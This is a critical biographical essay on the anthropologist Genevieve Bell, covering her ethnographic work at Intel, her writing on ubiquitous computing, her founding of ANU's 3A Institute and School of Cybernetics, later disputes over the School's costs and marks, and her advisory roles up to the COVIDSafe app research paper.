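# The career of Genevieve Bell at Intel and the Australian National University

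## Training in anthropology and research at Intel, 1990 to 2017

Genevieve Bell, an Australian cultural anthropologist born in Sydney in 1967, studied computer users for the American chip maker Intel for eighteen years, then returned to Australia to work at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. Cultural anthropologists study how groups of people live and what those people take their own customs to mean. Their characteristic method is ethnography, which involves spending time with people, watching them and asking them questions, rather than relying only on surveys or laboratory tests. At Intel, Bell used ethnography in user experience research, the study of how people use and feel about a product, to help shape its design.

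The Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation's *Bell, Genevieve* gives most of the dates in Bell's career. She earned a bachelor's degree at Bryn Mawr College in Pennsylvania in 1990 and a doctorate at Stanford University in 1998, and joined Intel that same year. In 2017 she moved to ANU to direct the 3A Institute, a new institute concerned with artificial intelligence, and from 2021 to 2023 she directed the university's School of Cybernetics. On 1 January 2024 she became ANU's Vice-Chancellor, the university's chief executive. She resigned in September 2025.

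### The Stanford thesis

Bell's training had little to do with computers. After her first degree she took master's degrees in anthropology at Bryn Mawr (1993) and Stanford (1994), and from 1996 to 1998 she taught anthropology and Native American studies at Stanford. Her doctoral thesis, *Telling Stories Out of School*, was about the Carlisle Indian Industrial School, which the United States government ran in a Pennsylvania military barracks from 1879 to 1918. People now remember the school for a phrase from a speech by its founder, the army lieutenant Richard Henry Pratt: "Kill the Indian, and save the man" (quoted in Fear-Segal). Carlisle was the first school for Native Americans to combine government funding, secular teaching, coeducation and a site away from the reservations, and at least twenty-five later boarding schools copied its design.

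Bell asked how the Carlisle school carried out state policy, how that policy shaped the pupils' experiences, and how the school affected their later lives. Some 8,500 students from at least seventy-five Native American nations attended. They learned to read, write and practise a trade, and by Bell's account they also learned "how to be Indian". These lessons about identity were not always voluntary, the pupils absorbed them unevenly, and the content changed over the years.

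Bell's sources were the school's own records and, at least in the plan, the memories of families. A National Science Foundation grant of $8,371 for 1995–96 went to a Stanford doctoral student for a dissertation on Carlisle. The student proposed to compare the records with interviews with descendants of former pupils in South Dakota, New Mexico, Arizona and New York, and to trace how successive cohorts changed as conditions in their home communities changed. The student is unnamed in the grant's public summary, but the university, subject and date all fit Bell.

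Bell herself has connected this work to her later career. In 2015 she told Willamette Week's *Hotseat* that a background in Native American ethnohistory and feminist theory had hardly prepared her for the technology industry, but that her methods had stayed "remarkably similar" to those of her student years. She still relied on fieldwork and believed that history has something to teach. Her subjects were similar too, in that neither Carlisle's pupils nor the families she later visited simply accepted what they were given, whether by the government or by American engineers with their own idea of how computers would be used.

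### Why a chip maker wanted anthropologists

Intel's processors reach the public inside other companies' machines, so the firm's growth depends on how many people want a computer and what they want it for. In the 1990s, Bell told Miller (2011) in *On Culture and Interaction Design*, the PC was moving from the office into the home, and nobody was sure what people would do with it there. Intel's phrase for her job was "finding new users and new usages". Her first brief was very broad. In an interview with Alexis Madrigal, excerpted by Little Green Footballs, she recalled that her boss asked for help with women and, when she asked which women, answered "All women."

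Intel was already doing ethnographic fieldwork when Bell arrived in 1998. Nafus, de Paula and colleagues (2009), all five of whom worked at Intel, recount the history in *Consumerization and Renewing Peoples and Practices Research*. They trace it to Intel Architecture Labs, an engineering organisation set up in 1991 to raise demand for PCs by extending what the machines could do. A few psychologists and engineers there, and later anthropologists, began making field visits to criticise and inspire the engineers' inventions. They called this "engineering ethnography", a term in print by 1996. By 2000 the group had taken the name People and Practices Research.

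Bell came to Intel through a chance conversation in a Silicon Valley bar, she told IT World Canada in *Anthropologist goes from iguanas to Intel*. A local entrepreneur asked what she did and decided that technology companies would pay for it. Six months later Intel hired her, aged 31, along with a second anthropologist. The pair held lunch meetings to persuade engineers that a thing is not worth making just because it can be made, but Bell said she thought the engineers "just thought we were good for a laugh."

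According to Nafus and colleagues, Intel's internal start-ups were competing for money during the internet boom, and managers used researchers' findings about "real people" and "real places", gathered through work such as household visits, to support or kill proposals. The group secured its position by working early, before anyone had designed the product, and left others to decide how to market a finished device and work out what customers would pay for it. Its studies therefore usually affected which proposals survived, which is hard to see from outside the company. IT World Canada gives an example of the kind of assumption at stake. A small Indian business pays a man to sit in the back room and press "connect" whenever the server drops its line. An American engineer would consider it progress to replace him with software, but the owner may not want to if the man is his cousin.

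### Inside Asia

The best documented of Bell's field studies had the working title "Inside Asia". She began it in the autumn of 2001, and Bell (2006), in *Satu Keluarga, Satu Komputer (One Home, One Computer)*, sets out the design: three or four cities in each country, at least five homes in each city, all broadly middle class but with very different experience of technology. In 2002 she worked in India in February and March, in Malaysia and Singapore in June and July, and in Indonesia in August. China, South Korea and Australia brought the total to one hundred households in nineteen cities and seven countries by the end of 2003, according to Bell (2005), in *The age of the thumb*. (IT World Canada's "hundreds of homes" is too high.)

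Bell took the method from the anthropologist George Marcus, who had argued that a researcher can pick an object and follow it from place to place instead of staying in one village. She followed information and communication technologies: computers, phones, internet cafés and the networks behind them. In each home she interviewed the family, joined in what they were doing, photographed the rooms and made an inventory of the devices, including a "genealogy" of how each had come into the house. Specialists on each region went with her and helped interpret the material. Intel paid the families, and Bell disguised their names.

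One household, in Pune in western India, kept the family PC in the parents' bedroom. The teenage son was its main user, but he could not browse the web unsupervised or chat online at all, since his parents thought he talked to his friends enough at school. His mother had taken a computer course but had no use for the PC. All the Indian households studied kept the computer in the parents' room, and mothers acted as gatekeepers. In Malaysia, many PCs were in children's bedrooms, while Singaporean families kept theirs in the study or living room. In Indonesia, Muslim households kept the computer further out of sight than Chinese-Indonesian households did.

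Bell argued from details like these that American makers had designed the PC as an office tool for one person doing one task, as terms like "desktop" and "in-box" still showed. Most Asian buyers would first use a computer at home, where the whole family shared it and it competed with the television, usually unsuccessfully. The television was on display in the living room, while the PC might be kept under a cloth somewhere else. Many machines ran pirated software and needed constant rebooting. "I don't have time to baby-sit a computer," one woman said. Bell concluded that the home had its own digital divide, by sex and age, which policies aimed at whole countries did not address.

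Mobile phones had been much more successful. In Pusan, a man Bell calls Mr Lee kept more than 500 numbers in eight folders, including one for his bowling club, and gave each folder its own ringtone. Korean grammar requires the right level of formality for the person addressed, so it helped him to know who was calling before he answered. He had also switched on location tracking for his teenage daughter's phone, accurate to 500 metres. Bell took such cases as evidence that the United States was "more the anomaly than the rule" in how it adopted technology.

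That goes somewhat beyond the data. A sample of a hundred urban middle-class homes, about five to a city, can show that an assumption fails and why, but it can't be used to estimate how common anything is. Bell warned that the near-universal PC ownership in her sample did not represent the general population.

The product most often traced to the study is the China Home Learning PC of 2005. Intel described it that year as an answer to Chinese parents' worries about using a computer for their children's education. Parents could lock the machine into a learning mode with a physical key, and the screen took pen input so that children could practise writing characters. The design anthropologist Dori Tunstall links the PC to fieldwork in an essay excerpted in 88 Bar's *Design + anthropology + China = parent lock PC?* She writes that Bell's team had found that Chinese parents saw the computer as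 a distraction from learning Mandarin, and that parents could see from across the room, by the position of the lock, which mode the child was in. Experientia's *The role of ethnographic research in driving technology innovation* summarises an article, also published on Intel's website, which presents the PC and a computer platform for China's nearly 200,000 internet cafés as products of the Asian research.

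IT World Canada, after interviewing Bell, wrote that her recommendations had led "in part" to the PC, which seems accurate. Intel did not name her in its announcement, which focused on four new design centres in Bangalore, Cairo, São Paulo and Shanghai, each with its own local ethnographers. Not everyone admired the PC. The designer who posted Tunstall's essay had worked on a similar lock at Microsoft Research in Beijing and had come to think that designers should get parents and children talking rather than help parents lock children out. This is a fair objection to the whole method, because Bell's team had listened to the parents and the resulting PC favoured their wishes over their children's.

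### Posts at Intel, 2005 to 2016

In January 2005 Intel reorganised its divisions around uses of its chips and created a Digital Home Group for living-room entertainment and consumer electronics. Bell joined it that year, one of three anthropologists whom Intel moved from research into groups closer to product development. Biographies usually say that she founded Intel's first User Experience Group there in 2005, but the evidence from the time is a little less clear. An author's note to one of her articles from those years describes her as directing "a small interdisciplinary team" in the digital home field. Stanford University's *Genevieve Bell* (2009), a speaker's biography, gives her title as director of the User Experience Group. The Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation dates that post to 2010–14, but the Stanford page shows that she already held it in 2009. It is also uncertain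 whether the group was Intel's first, since a list of Intel papers compiled by Experientia includes one from August 2005 by a member of a "User Centered Design Team" in another division.

The record of her later posts is clearer. In 2008 Intel made her an Intel Fellow, its second-highest rank for technical staff, below Senior Fellow. On 30 June 2010 Intel (2010) announced that Bell would head a new research division, Interaction and Experience Research. It differed from the group she had first joined. By late 2011 it had nearly a hundred people, including physicists and computer scientists, and it built prototypes as well as studying users.

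In *Anthropology in tech*, written for the BBC, Bell (2011) described a fieldwork project in which her team asked drivers in Singapore, Malaysia, China and Australia to let them empty their cars onto a tarpaulin and photograph everything. Intel expected cars to use more and more chips. The researchers were surprised that Malaysian and Singaporean drivers kept *ang pow* packets, the lucky envelopes of money given at Chinese New Year, in their cars all year round. Bell interpreted this as a sign that people used their cars to keep themselves socially as well as physically safe, but she did not say how chip designers should respond.

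Intel made her a vice president in 2014. Willamette Week reported in 2015 that she was in charge of "Corporate Sensing & Insights", a post that the Encyclopedia of Australian Science and Innovation places in the corporate strategy office. She became a Senior Fellow in 2016.

Many biographies add that she was the first woman to hold that rank. iTnews' *ANU poaches Intel's Dr Genevieve Bell* (2017) and Webstock's *Genevieve Bell*, a conference biography written as she was about to join ANU, include the claim in almost the same words, which suggests a single source. Neither cites Intel. The claim may well be true, but it is unconfirmed.

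### "Divining a Digital Future"

While at Intel, Bell also wrote about ubiquitous computing, or "ubicomp", with Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine. Ubicomp was the idea that computing would move from mainframes and desktop PCs to small, powerful devices that people wear, carry or build into their surroundings. Researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, chiefly Mark Weiser, set out the programme in the late 1980s.

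In *Yesterday's tomorrows*, Bell and Dourish (2006) observed that most branches of computer science build on a set of technical problems and a body of past results. Ubiquitous computing has less of both, and instead brings very different technologies together around a shared picture of the future. That picture was by then well over a decade old, but researchers still described it as about to come true. Bell and Dourish thought it already had, and that researchers had failed to notice because they were expecting something different. According to a passage quoted in Experientia's *Ubiquitous computing is messy*, the promised world was "clean and orderly", with every device working smoothly with every other, whereas the one that arrived was a patchwork. Bell and Dourish therefore called for a "ubicomp of the present", which would study how people in different countries live with the computing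 they have.

Singapore and South Korea were their main cases, and Bell's own fieldwork shows why they suited the argument. Singapore's government had paid for an island-wide high-speed data network. In Pusan in 2003, Mr Lee, an ordinary father, was using his phone to check where his daughter was because she was coming home later. Location-aware devices were common in ubicomp laboratories, but this one was in use within a family, where it raised questions of trust and control.

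Dourish and Bell expanded this into a book, *Divining a Digital Future: Mess and Mythology in Ubiquitous Computing* (MIT Press, 2011), with chapters on mobility, privacy and domestic life. By "myth" they mean a story that gives a group direction and expresses its values, as myths do in any culture, rather than a falsehood. "Mess" is the everyday practice that the story leaves out. One of their targets was Moore's Law, which is closely associated with Bell's employer, Intel. It is the observation, dating from 1965, that the number of components on a chip doubles roughly every eighteen months. In an earlier paper, Dourish and Bell wrote that it now "drives rather than describes" engineering research and may have become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

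Whether ubiquitous computing had arrived by 2006 depends on how it is defined. Many small networked devices were plainly in daily use, but they did not work together so well that nobody noticed them, and a researcher could reply that the field was right to keep working towards that. Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, called the 2006 paper's argument interesting but doubted that it "can really be sustained". He also complained that it was unoriginal to say that the future is here but unevenly distributed, an echo of the novelist William Gibson. He did allow that the argument counted against the more pristine visions of networked computing. A reviewer in *Information Research* found *Divining a digital future* very interesting but wished that its authors had never coined "the dreadful term 'ubicomp'", which is unfair to them, since the field had been using the word for years.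 Vines, who reviewed the book for the journal *Leonardo*, opened with designers' preoccupation with technology that fits seamlessly into everyday life, so he at least thought the book was criticising something real.

Bell's own employer might have been a better target for a critic, because in 2010 Intel made the kind of promise that the book criticized a year later. It launched her division with the promise to "reinvent the computing experience in ways we can only begin to imagine", and showed reporters a prototype meant to read a user's thoughts so that nobody would need to type.

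### How much of the change was hers

Publicity about Bell tends to give her all the credit. WISELI's *Genevieve Bell* (2011), a speaker's biography from a University of Wisconsin institute, says that she "fundamentally changed how Intel envisions, plans, and develops its platforms". Silicon Republic said she had persuaded the company to start employing social scientists.

The second claim is wrong. Intel had social scientists from the early 1990s, and when Bell introduced her new division in 2010, she said it would build on fifteen years of research, which would have begun about three years before she joined. Scientific American's *Intel Sees a Future Where We Will Form “Relationships” with Our Gadgets* correctly calls her one of the company's first social scientists. Others also led comparable work. Inside Asia was one of at least six projects that People and Practices Research listed, and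 Tony Salvador directed a laboratory of social scientists and business analysts within Interaction and Experience Research, according to Intel's *Tony Salvador*.

Her colleagues' account of their history at Intel casts doubt on the larger claim that she changed how the company plans its products. Nafus and colleagues credit "visionary individuals", in the plural, with winning social science its place, but they describe their own experience as one of "having been shaped by the business". The record supports that description. The internet boom gave the researchers their first customers inside the firm. When it ended, Architecture Labs closed in 2001 and the group had to find a new purpose. About half its members left for new lines of business in digital homes, health and emerging markets, and by 2009 those who remained were facing another reorganisation. How well ethnographers did at Intel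 depended on whether the company was looking for markets beyond its core business, which no anthropologist controlled.

Bell still deserves considerable credit. She led the Asian study, which has a plausible link to a product that went on sale, and she rose higher than a social scientist could have expected to in a company of engineers. In the early 2000s she belonged to a team of eleven or twelve. By 2011 she directed its successor, which had nearly a hundred members, though many were technologists rather than researchers who studied people. Experientia's *Experience-based product design from Intel* reports that she told Intel's developers in 2010 that users were now as important to the company as silicon. That cannot have been true of Intel's budget, but it was probably what its executives had learned to say, and Bell had done as much as anyone to teach them.

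In January 2017 Bell announced that she was leaving for a chair in engineering and computer science at ANU. She kept her title of Intel Senior Fellow, which later caused trouble. The post was in partnership with Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency. Its chief executive, Adrian Turner, said ANU had asked her to work out how data science, design and ethnography might together change the way people do engineering.

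## The 3A Institute and the School of Cybernetics, 2017 to 2023

Bell started work at ANU in February 2017. Brian Schmidt, the Nobel Prize-winning astronomer who was then Vice-Chancellor, had recruited her to help change how the university taught engineering and computer science. *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*, an article by the education journalist Julie Hare in the newsletter The Hare Report, quotes Bell's account from a 2022 interview. Schmidt wanted engineers who paid attention to the human side of their work, and he told her, "It is time to come home." Bell had not wanted to leave Silicon Valley, but she said she was most motivated by "a problem so big it seems insurmountable".

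Bell was the first of five Entrepreneurial Fellows whom ANU planned to appoint under Schmidt's scheme, according to Technology Decisions' *Institute part of ANU's 10-year tech plan*. She was also the first holder of the Florence Violet McKenzie Chair, named after Australia's first female electrical engineer. In September 2017 ANU and Data61 founded the Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute, or 3A Institute, with Bell as director.

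ANU said the institute would build "a new applied science" to manage an economy that increasingly runs on data and technology. It promised a set of critical questions, an intellectual agenda, a first cohort of scholars and a first wave of certified practitioners. The new science was to exist within five years, according to The Canberra Times' *Australian National University announces artificial intelligence expansion*. In *After the Pandemic* (2021), the text of her Garran Oration, an annual lecture on public administration, Bell said she had set out to establish "a new branch of engineering" that would take AI "safely, sustainably, and responsibly to scale". By "scale" she meant AI at work in ordinary machines and services all over the world. The institute called such machines cyber-physical systems, in which software acts on physical things.

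### Six questions and a lift

The institute started from questions. Bell, Daniell and McLennan (2019), all three writing from the institute, published a version for policymakers. Three of the questions come from the institute's name:

- **Autonomy** is the degree to which a system, or part of it, can decide what to do "without an operator or other constraints".
- **Agency** concerns whether the system acts or exerts power on behalf of others, whether it bears responsibility, and which laws and controls apply to it.
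- **Assurance** covers safety, ethics, risk, security and policing, and how to reassure people that they are safe.

The other questions are about indicators (how to measure success, and whether the measures fit the future people want), interfaces (how people know they are dealing with the system, and how doing so changes it) and purpose, which is the most important according to the article. Someone has to decide where the system begins and ends before asking any of these questions.

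Bell took the list to a much larger audience in October 2020 with a TED talk, *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI*, which has had nearly two million views. She renamed the last question "intentionality" and asked what a system's purpose is and who sets it. Her main example was a modern office lift, which can predict where passengers will be before anyone presses a button and saves electricity by grouping their journeys. She liked dull examples, and told the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia that when miners in the Pilbara, in Western Australia, asked her over dinner what AI was, she talked about "banal pieces of technology".

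Such a lift is partly autonomous because its software chooses which car to send and where to park the idle ones, but the cars can only go up and down. Its agency is limited because it acts on behalf of the building's owner and firefighters can override it. If it strands somebody, the owner, the manufacturer and the maintenance firm may disagree about who is responsible. Assurance used to mean an inspector checking the cables and brakes, but this does not cover software that changes its behaviour as it learns. The obvious indicator is average waiting time, which the software could reduce by neglecting the top floor or closing the doors too fast for someone in a wheelchair. The interface may confuse a visitor who finds no buttons inside, because passengers now choose their floor in the lobby. The owner's intent may be to move people quickly, cut the power bill or keep visitors away from certain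 floors, and these aims conflict.

The questions are useful as a checklist, because an engineer who works through them will find problems that a specification for motors and software would miss. But an engineer cannot learn from them how much extra waiting is acceptable to save a given amount of electricity, or what test the learning software must pass. An established branch of engineering has agreed methods and standards as well as questions. The terms also vary a little in meaning. In the 2019 article, agency is mainly about acting for others, while in the TED talk, according to a summary by Video Highlight, it is about the controls that stop a system from doing certain things, which most engineers would count as assurance. Bell and colleagues called the questions a beginning, which the institute would "test and iterate".

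### Why cybernetics

Bell turned to cybernetics, a field from the 1940s, for a theory behind the questions. Cybernetics is the study of how feedback steers systems of people, machines and surroundings. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener took the name from the Greek for "helmsman". In the Garran Oration, Bell defined feedback as "where the output of a system is also its future input".

The lift has a feedback loop of this kind. Sensors count the people waiting in the lobby, the software sends cars down, and the queue shrinks. The sensors then pass on a lower number, so the software sends fewer cars. The passengers are part of the loop too. If office workers notice that the lifts are fast at ten to nine, more of them will arrive then, and the software will learn from a crowd it helped to create. Someone who studied only the software would not understand why more people were arriving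 at that time. Bell's case for reviving cybernetics rests on examples like this. She wanted engineers to study AI as part of a system that includes the people who use it and the place where it runs.

She backed this with a history of the field in her essay *Touching the future*, published in Griffith Review in 2021, which contrasted the Macy Conferences with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956. The ten Macy Conferences, held between 1946 and 1953, brought mathematicians and physicists together with psychiatrists and anthropologists, and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson helped to organise them. The Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, drew on some of the same people. But its plan was to make machines that used language, formed abstractions and improved themselves, and Bell argued that it left out "people, culture and a sense of the broader world".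 She and Dourish had made much the same complaint about ubiquitous computing fifteen years earlier, that technologists had fallen for a tidy picture of the future and ignored how people live. Cybernetics also gave her a founding story that included anthropologists from the start, which ubiquitous computing had not.

Her other model was the Brewarrina fish traps, long curves of stone in the Barwon River in New South Wales, on the land of the Ngemba people. She visited them in December 2018. Estimates of their age range from 4,000 to 40,000 years. The traps hold fish at different river heights, and generations of Aboriginal people had to understand the water and the fish and keep repairing the walls for them to work. Bell thought the traps were a better guide for AI than anything in Silicon Valley, because their builders had designed them to last and to suit their surroundings.

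The history is persuasive about what AI researchers neglected, but it is a weaker argument for cybernetics as the remedy. Bell admitted in the Garran Oration that on one reading cybernetics had failed, but she argued that it had survived in other forms, leaving traces in the internet, the personal computer and digital art. That may be true, but such widespread influence is hard to test, and influence on art and computing does not show that an engineer who studies cybernetics will build a safer lift. Her remark in the 2021 essay that the AI promised in 1956 "has not emerged" also dated quickly, because within two years millions of people were talking to machines that used language fluently.

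### What Bell told the public about AI

In October 2017, within weeks of founding the institute, Bell gave the Boyer Lectures, an annual series of talks on the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster. She used them to ask "what it means to be human, and Australian, in a digital world", in the words of the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Distinguished Professor Genevieve Bell*.

She was more specific about risk when she spoke to public servants in Canberra in March 2018. According to the transcript, *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector* (2018), she told them that AI was "no more and no less than the steam engine", and that they should be discussing the trains and boats it would power. She said people constantly asked her when the robots would kill everyone, and told the audience "I'm here to tell you not this week" before turning to data.

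Bell argued that data is always about the past and always incomplete. If a government used AI to set fair salaries and trained it on existing pay, the tool would make the gender pay gap permanent. By her figures, women in Australia had been earning 70 to 80 cents for each dollar men earned. Rules written by people have the same weakness. The founder of an American dating site was so sure that men only liked shorter women that he built this into the matching, until a man who preferred tall women sued. Her third case was a Google photo-labelling tool that had labelled Black people as gorillas. Google had trained it on the photos its users happened to upload, and the staff who checked the tool saw their own faces in it and did not notice who was missing.

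Privacy was another worry, because a company needs personal data only once to build a model from it, so a single leak may be enough to cause harm. *Touching the future* also raised concerns about energy use, citing an estimate that data centres used over 200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about 1 per cent of world demand.

These are real harms, and Bell explained them well to people who were about to buy such systems. Her usual remedy was to involve more kinds of people. In *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), she wrote that the world was not prepared for the scale of new technology without "diverse voices from a vast range of disciplines". A more varied team would probably have caught the mistake in the Google case. It is less clear that one would solve the problem of the electricity bill, or of a system that its own makers cannot control. Bell had little to say about that last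 danger, although autonomy was the first word in her institute's name. In a 2023 interview, *Cyberneticist Genevieve Bell*, Gibb introduced her as someone who would "like a word" with anyone expecting to serve AI overlords, but joking about the danger does not refute it.

Bell gave the fullest statement of her approach in the Garran Oration in November 2021. She said the pandemic and the bushfires of 2019–20 had made Australians notice systems they normally ignored, such as supply chains and vaccine distribution, because those systems had broken down. She argued that governments should learn to see such systems before they fail, and should stop treating technology as neutral, since every system, from a telehealth rebate to the rules for charging electric cars, reflects somebody's view of how things ought to work. She said she would not lay out a detailed cybernetic approach for government,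 and the speech offered officials little guidance on what to do differently. Instead, she described the habits of organisations that do cybernetics well: long conversations, a tolerance for disagreement and a willingness to let others change one's work.

### From institute to school

The 3A Institute's main product was a master's degree in applied cybernetics, which took its first 16 students in 2019. By the time of the TED talk, there had been two cohorts of master's students and one of doctoral students. The master's is a full-time course of four subjects, taught in person from February to November. The university caps it at 20 students a year. The School of Cybernetics looks for people from varied backgrounds. According to its *Application Pack 2026*, it expects applicants to have earlier study in any discipline or relevant professional experience, such as fifteen years of highly skilled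 work, though this is not a formal entry requirement.

ANU turned the institute into a School of Cybernetics in January 2021, with Bell as director, and held the official launch in November 2022. She called it the university's first new school in more than thirty years. In 2023 it had the equivalent of 18 full-time academics and 20 other staff, according to internal figures that Hare obtained.

The institute worked with the Department of Defence and the Prime Minister's department on DSTG's *Case Study*, which tested a method for ethical AI on a hypothetical battlefield command system. In 2022 the School published reports on the library of the future and on gender and AI. It also held an exhibition of more than a hundred works of creative technology, which ANU School of Cybernetics' *Australian Cybernetic* (2022) presents as a successor to a famous 1968 London show. Bell remained director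 until the end of 2023, and that year she also led a report on generative AI for the federal government.

### Doubts about cost, marks and professors

Criticism of the School became public in 2025, when Bell was Vice-Chancellor and cutting budgets elsewhere. Hare first reported it in the Australian Financial Review. The student paper Woroni followed with *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, and Hare returned to the subject in her newsletter in mid-2026. The three accounts are not fully independent, because all of them took the School's grades from an anonymous whistleblower.

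The financial figures are the most damaging. According to confidential documents seen by The Hare Report, the School received A$258,000 in 2023 from fees, philanthropy and research, and cost A$7 million to run. It had the equivalent of 28.2 full-time students, so the university had to find about A$228,000 for each from other sources. The School of Music, which ANU later proposed to cut because of its expense, needed A$22,000 per student. Dividing a school's whole budget by its students is a harsh measure when staff also do research and public work, but the School's research income and donations did not cover the cost of that work either.

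A former senior academic offered Hare a reasonable defence. ANU budgets by college, and the School of Computing, in the same college, made a surplus of about A$24 million, so the university could choose to support a small postgraduate school for strategic reasons. That choice is harder to judge without knowing what the students paid. ANU told Hare that scholarships generally came from "industry and general revenue", but would not say how many cybernetics students had them. Woroni reported that most students were on tax-free scholarships of A$34,000.

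Hare's claim of a 30 per cent dropout rate looks wrong. She compares 121 enrolments since 2019 with 89 graduates, but in the same article she reports 15 students enrolled in 2026 and eight more who were active but not enrolled that semester. If the 121 includes these 23 students, nine people have left without the degree, or about 7 per cent.

The marks are harder to explain. The whistleblower found that from 2019 to 2024, 91 per cent of grades were high distinctions, the top grade, 7 per cent were distinctions and 2 per cent were credits, and nobody failed or got a bare pass. ANU replied that small cohorts "often have higher grades". Students chosen by interview may well do better than average, but the figures cover six cohorts, and all 16 students in the first received high distinctions. It is unclear whether the university investigated. In *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic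 Board*, Fenwicke (2025), a local editor, used freedom of information law to request the board's communications about whether to investigate. ANU sent her a notice of practical refusal in November 2025 and treated the request as withdrawn when she did not reply within 14 days.

Both publications also criticised the School for making people professors who had no doctorate and little published research. ANU told Woroni that the appointments had followed all relevant procedures. Hare wrote that the national regulator requires anyone teaching a master's course to hold a PhD, but the national standards also accept equivalent professional experience. She also mentioned that ANU had suspended Bell in January 2026 over one promotion, but left out the result. Future Campus' *The Week That Was* (2026) reported that an independent investigator found the allegations not substantiated on 25 March and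 that ANU reinstated Bell the next day.

Woroni originally reported that the School had the highest staff-to-student ratio on campus and that every student was on a scholarship. ANU asked for a retraction, and in January 2026 the paper kept the article but changed these claims to "among the highest" and "most", and apologised. The amended ratio still compares 28 academics with 15 doctoral students and leaves out the master's students. Woroni also claimed that the School "produces little research", but gave no count of publications.

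Bell answered Hare through a lawyer, who sent a legal threat and a copy of ANU's reply to a question from Senator David Pocock. ANU said in the reply that the School had taken the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college and that its headcount had fallen by about 30 per cent. Hare's figures, which count full-time equivalents, show a smaller drop, from 38 in 2023 to 30 in September 2025. Support staff accounted for the whole drop, while the number of academics rose from 18 to 22.

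The School was still open and taking master's students in 2026. The year before, it had been a finalist in the AI awards of the Australian Financial Review, which had published the complaints about it. Early in 2026 it announced its first two graduates with a PhD in cybernetics. The 3A Institute, founded more than eight years earlier, had hoped to create a new science in five years. Bell remained a distinguished professor there, on paid leave until January 2027.

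## Advice to governments, a bank board seat and honours

Bell began advising governments while she was still at Intel. In 2008 South Australia made her its fifteenth Thinker in Residence, under a scheme that brought outside experts to Adelaide to advise on policy. She was asked to identify directions and opportunities for the whole state in new digital technologies. This work became more pressing in April 2009, when the federal government announced the National Broadband Network, a A$43 billion plan to bring fast internet to homes and workplaces across the country.

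### Broadband in South Australia

Bell decided to do fieldwork, which she suspected "puzzled and frightened" some of the officials she dealt with. Bell (2009) recounts in *Getting Connected, Staying Connected* that she and her helpers drove 14,000 kilometres and visited 45 communities, talking to people in homes, classrooms, council offices and pubs. They held open meetings in five towns and worked with ten young people from the Riverland, a region in the state's east, who wrote their own report. A website and postage-paid postcards brought in more than a thousand stories in five months. People who send in stories about technology are probably keener on it than their neighbours, but the visits reached many who were not.

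South Australia was at least ten percentage points behind the rest of the country in broadband, but the differences within the state were much larger. In the mining town of Roxby Downs, 86 per cent of households had the internet, compared with 2 per cent in the APY Lands, a large Aboriginal-owned area in the far north-west.

Cost and distance accounted for some of this, but Bell's most useful finding was about installing and maintaining equipment. An Aboriginal elder told her that the trouble with white people was that they "aren't interested in anything they can't put a ribbon around." One technician, Rick, looked after the computers in more than fifty schools north of Port Augusta, and at one of them a pile of laptops was waiting for him to connect them to the server. The Aboriginal community of Koonibba waited six months for a working satellite dish and needed four tradesmen to install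 it. New buildings in the APY Lands stood empty because they needed a broadband connection or a service call.

Several of her thirteen recommendations came from these visits. She advised the state to train people in the regions to install and repair equipment, and to include money for servicing in every government technology grant. She also preferred wireless for 94 towns with fewer than 1,000 people that the national network did not plan to reach by cable, because she thought satellite was too expensive for them. She cited a state project on the Yorke Peninsula that used a wireless standard called WiMAX. Her employer, Intel, was promoting WiMAX heavily at the time and so had an interest in the advice, but the project was a fair example.

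Other recommendations asked the state to fund or extend existing policies. The most ambitious was for "digital citizenship". Bell admired South Korea, where government campaigns had presented home broadband as part of being a good citizen, and she wanted a similar effort in Australia. But a campaign to change attitudes would not address the reasons people had given her for not getting connected. One farmer said he already got the football on television and did his banking by phone, and that for the price of a two-year contract he could buy a cattle dog that would "be working tomorrow". An Aboriginal elder had more urgent concerns, including reconciliation and self-determination. Bell's better argument was that people without a connection were losing touch with essential services.

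The premier, Mike Rann, welcomed the report. Bell wrote that her residency had already helped bring about a government taskforce on community engagement and online democracy, but it is unclear how many of the thirteen recommendations the state carried out. She expected the national network to be fully working in 2013, but it was not finished until 2020, and it served many remote places by satellite after all.

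### The national council and the COVIDSafe app

Bell's next advisory posts were national. The federal government named the expert members of its new National Science and Technology Council in the week before Christmas 2018, according to Campus Morning Mail's *Appointments of the summer*. The Council advises the Prime Minister, who chairs it, and other ministers on matters such as emerging technologies, health and science education. The Minister for Industry, Science and Technology's *New members appointed to National Science and Technology Advisory Council* lists six experts, including Bell, the only social scientist, and Brian Schmidt, who had recruited her to ANU.

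Members of the National Science and Technology Council received A$1,088 a day, and Bell's first term ran from January 2019 to the end of 2022, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Portfolio appointments and vacancies*. Her second began in February 2023. She attended her last meeting in November 2025. *National Science and Technology Council 21st meeting* (2025), from Australia's Chief Scientist, records that the Council approved advice on research infrastructure and on countering misinformation at that meeting. The Council gives its advice as a body and tables no annual report, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the advice was hers.

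Bell joined the Australian Human Rights Commission's expert reference group on human rights and technology in 2018. The Commission's final report, in 2021, called for a pause on high-risk uses of facial recognition and for an AI safety commissioner. The group was advisory, and the recommendations were the Commission's rather than Bell's.

Her part in the government's advice on COVIDSafe is much clearer. The government launched this phone app on 26 April 2020 to help health officials trace people who had been near someone with COVID-19. It used Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, to record which other users were nearby and for how long. If a user tested positive, officials could ask them to upload the record, and would then ring the contacts who might be at risk. The app did not track users' locations.

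The health minister, Greg Hunt, asked what would motivate people to download the COVIDSafe app and keep using it. The Rapid Research Information Forum, a group chaired by the Chief Scientist that summarised evidence for ministers during the pandemic, responded with a paper. *What motivates people to download and continue to use the COVIDSafe app* (2020) lists Bell as lead author, with nine contributing authors from philosophy, psychology, law, media studies and other fields.

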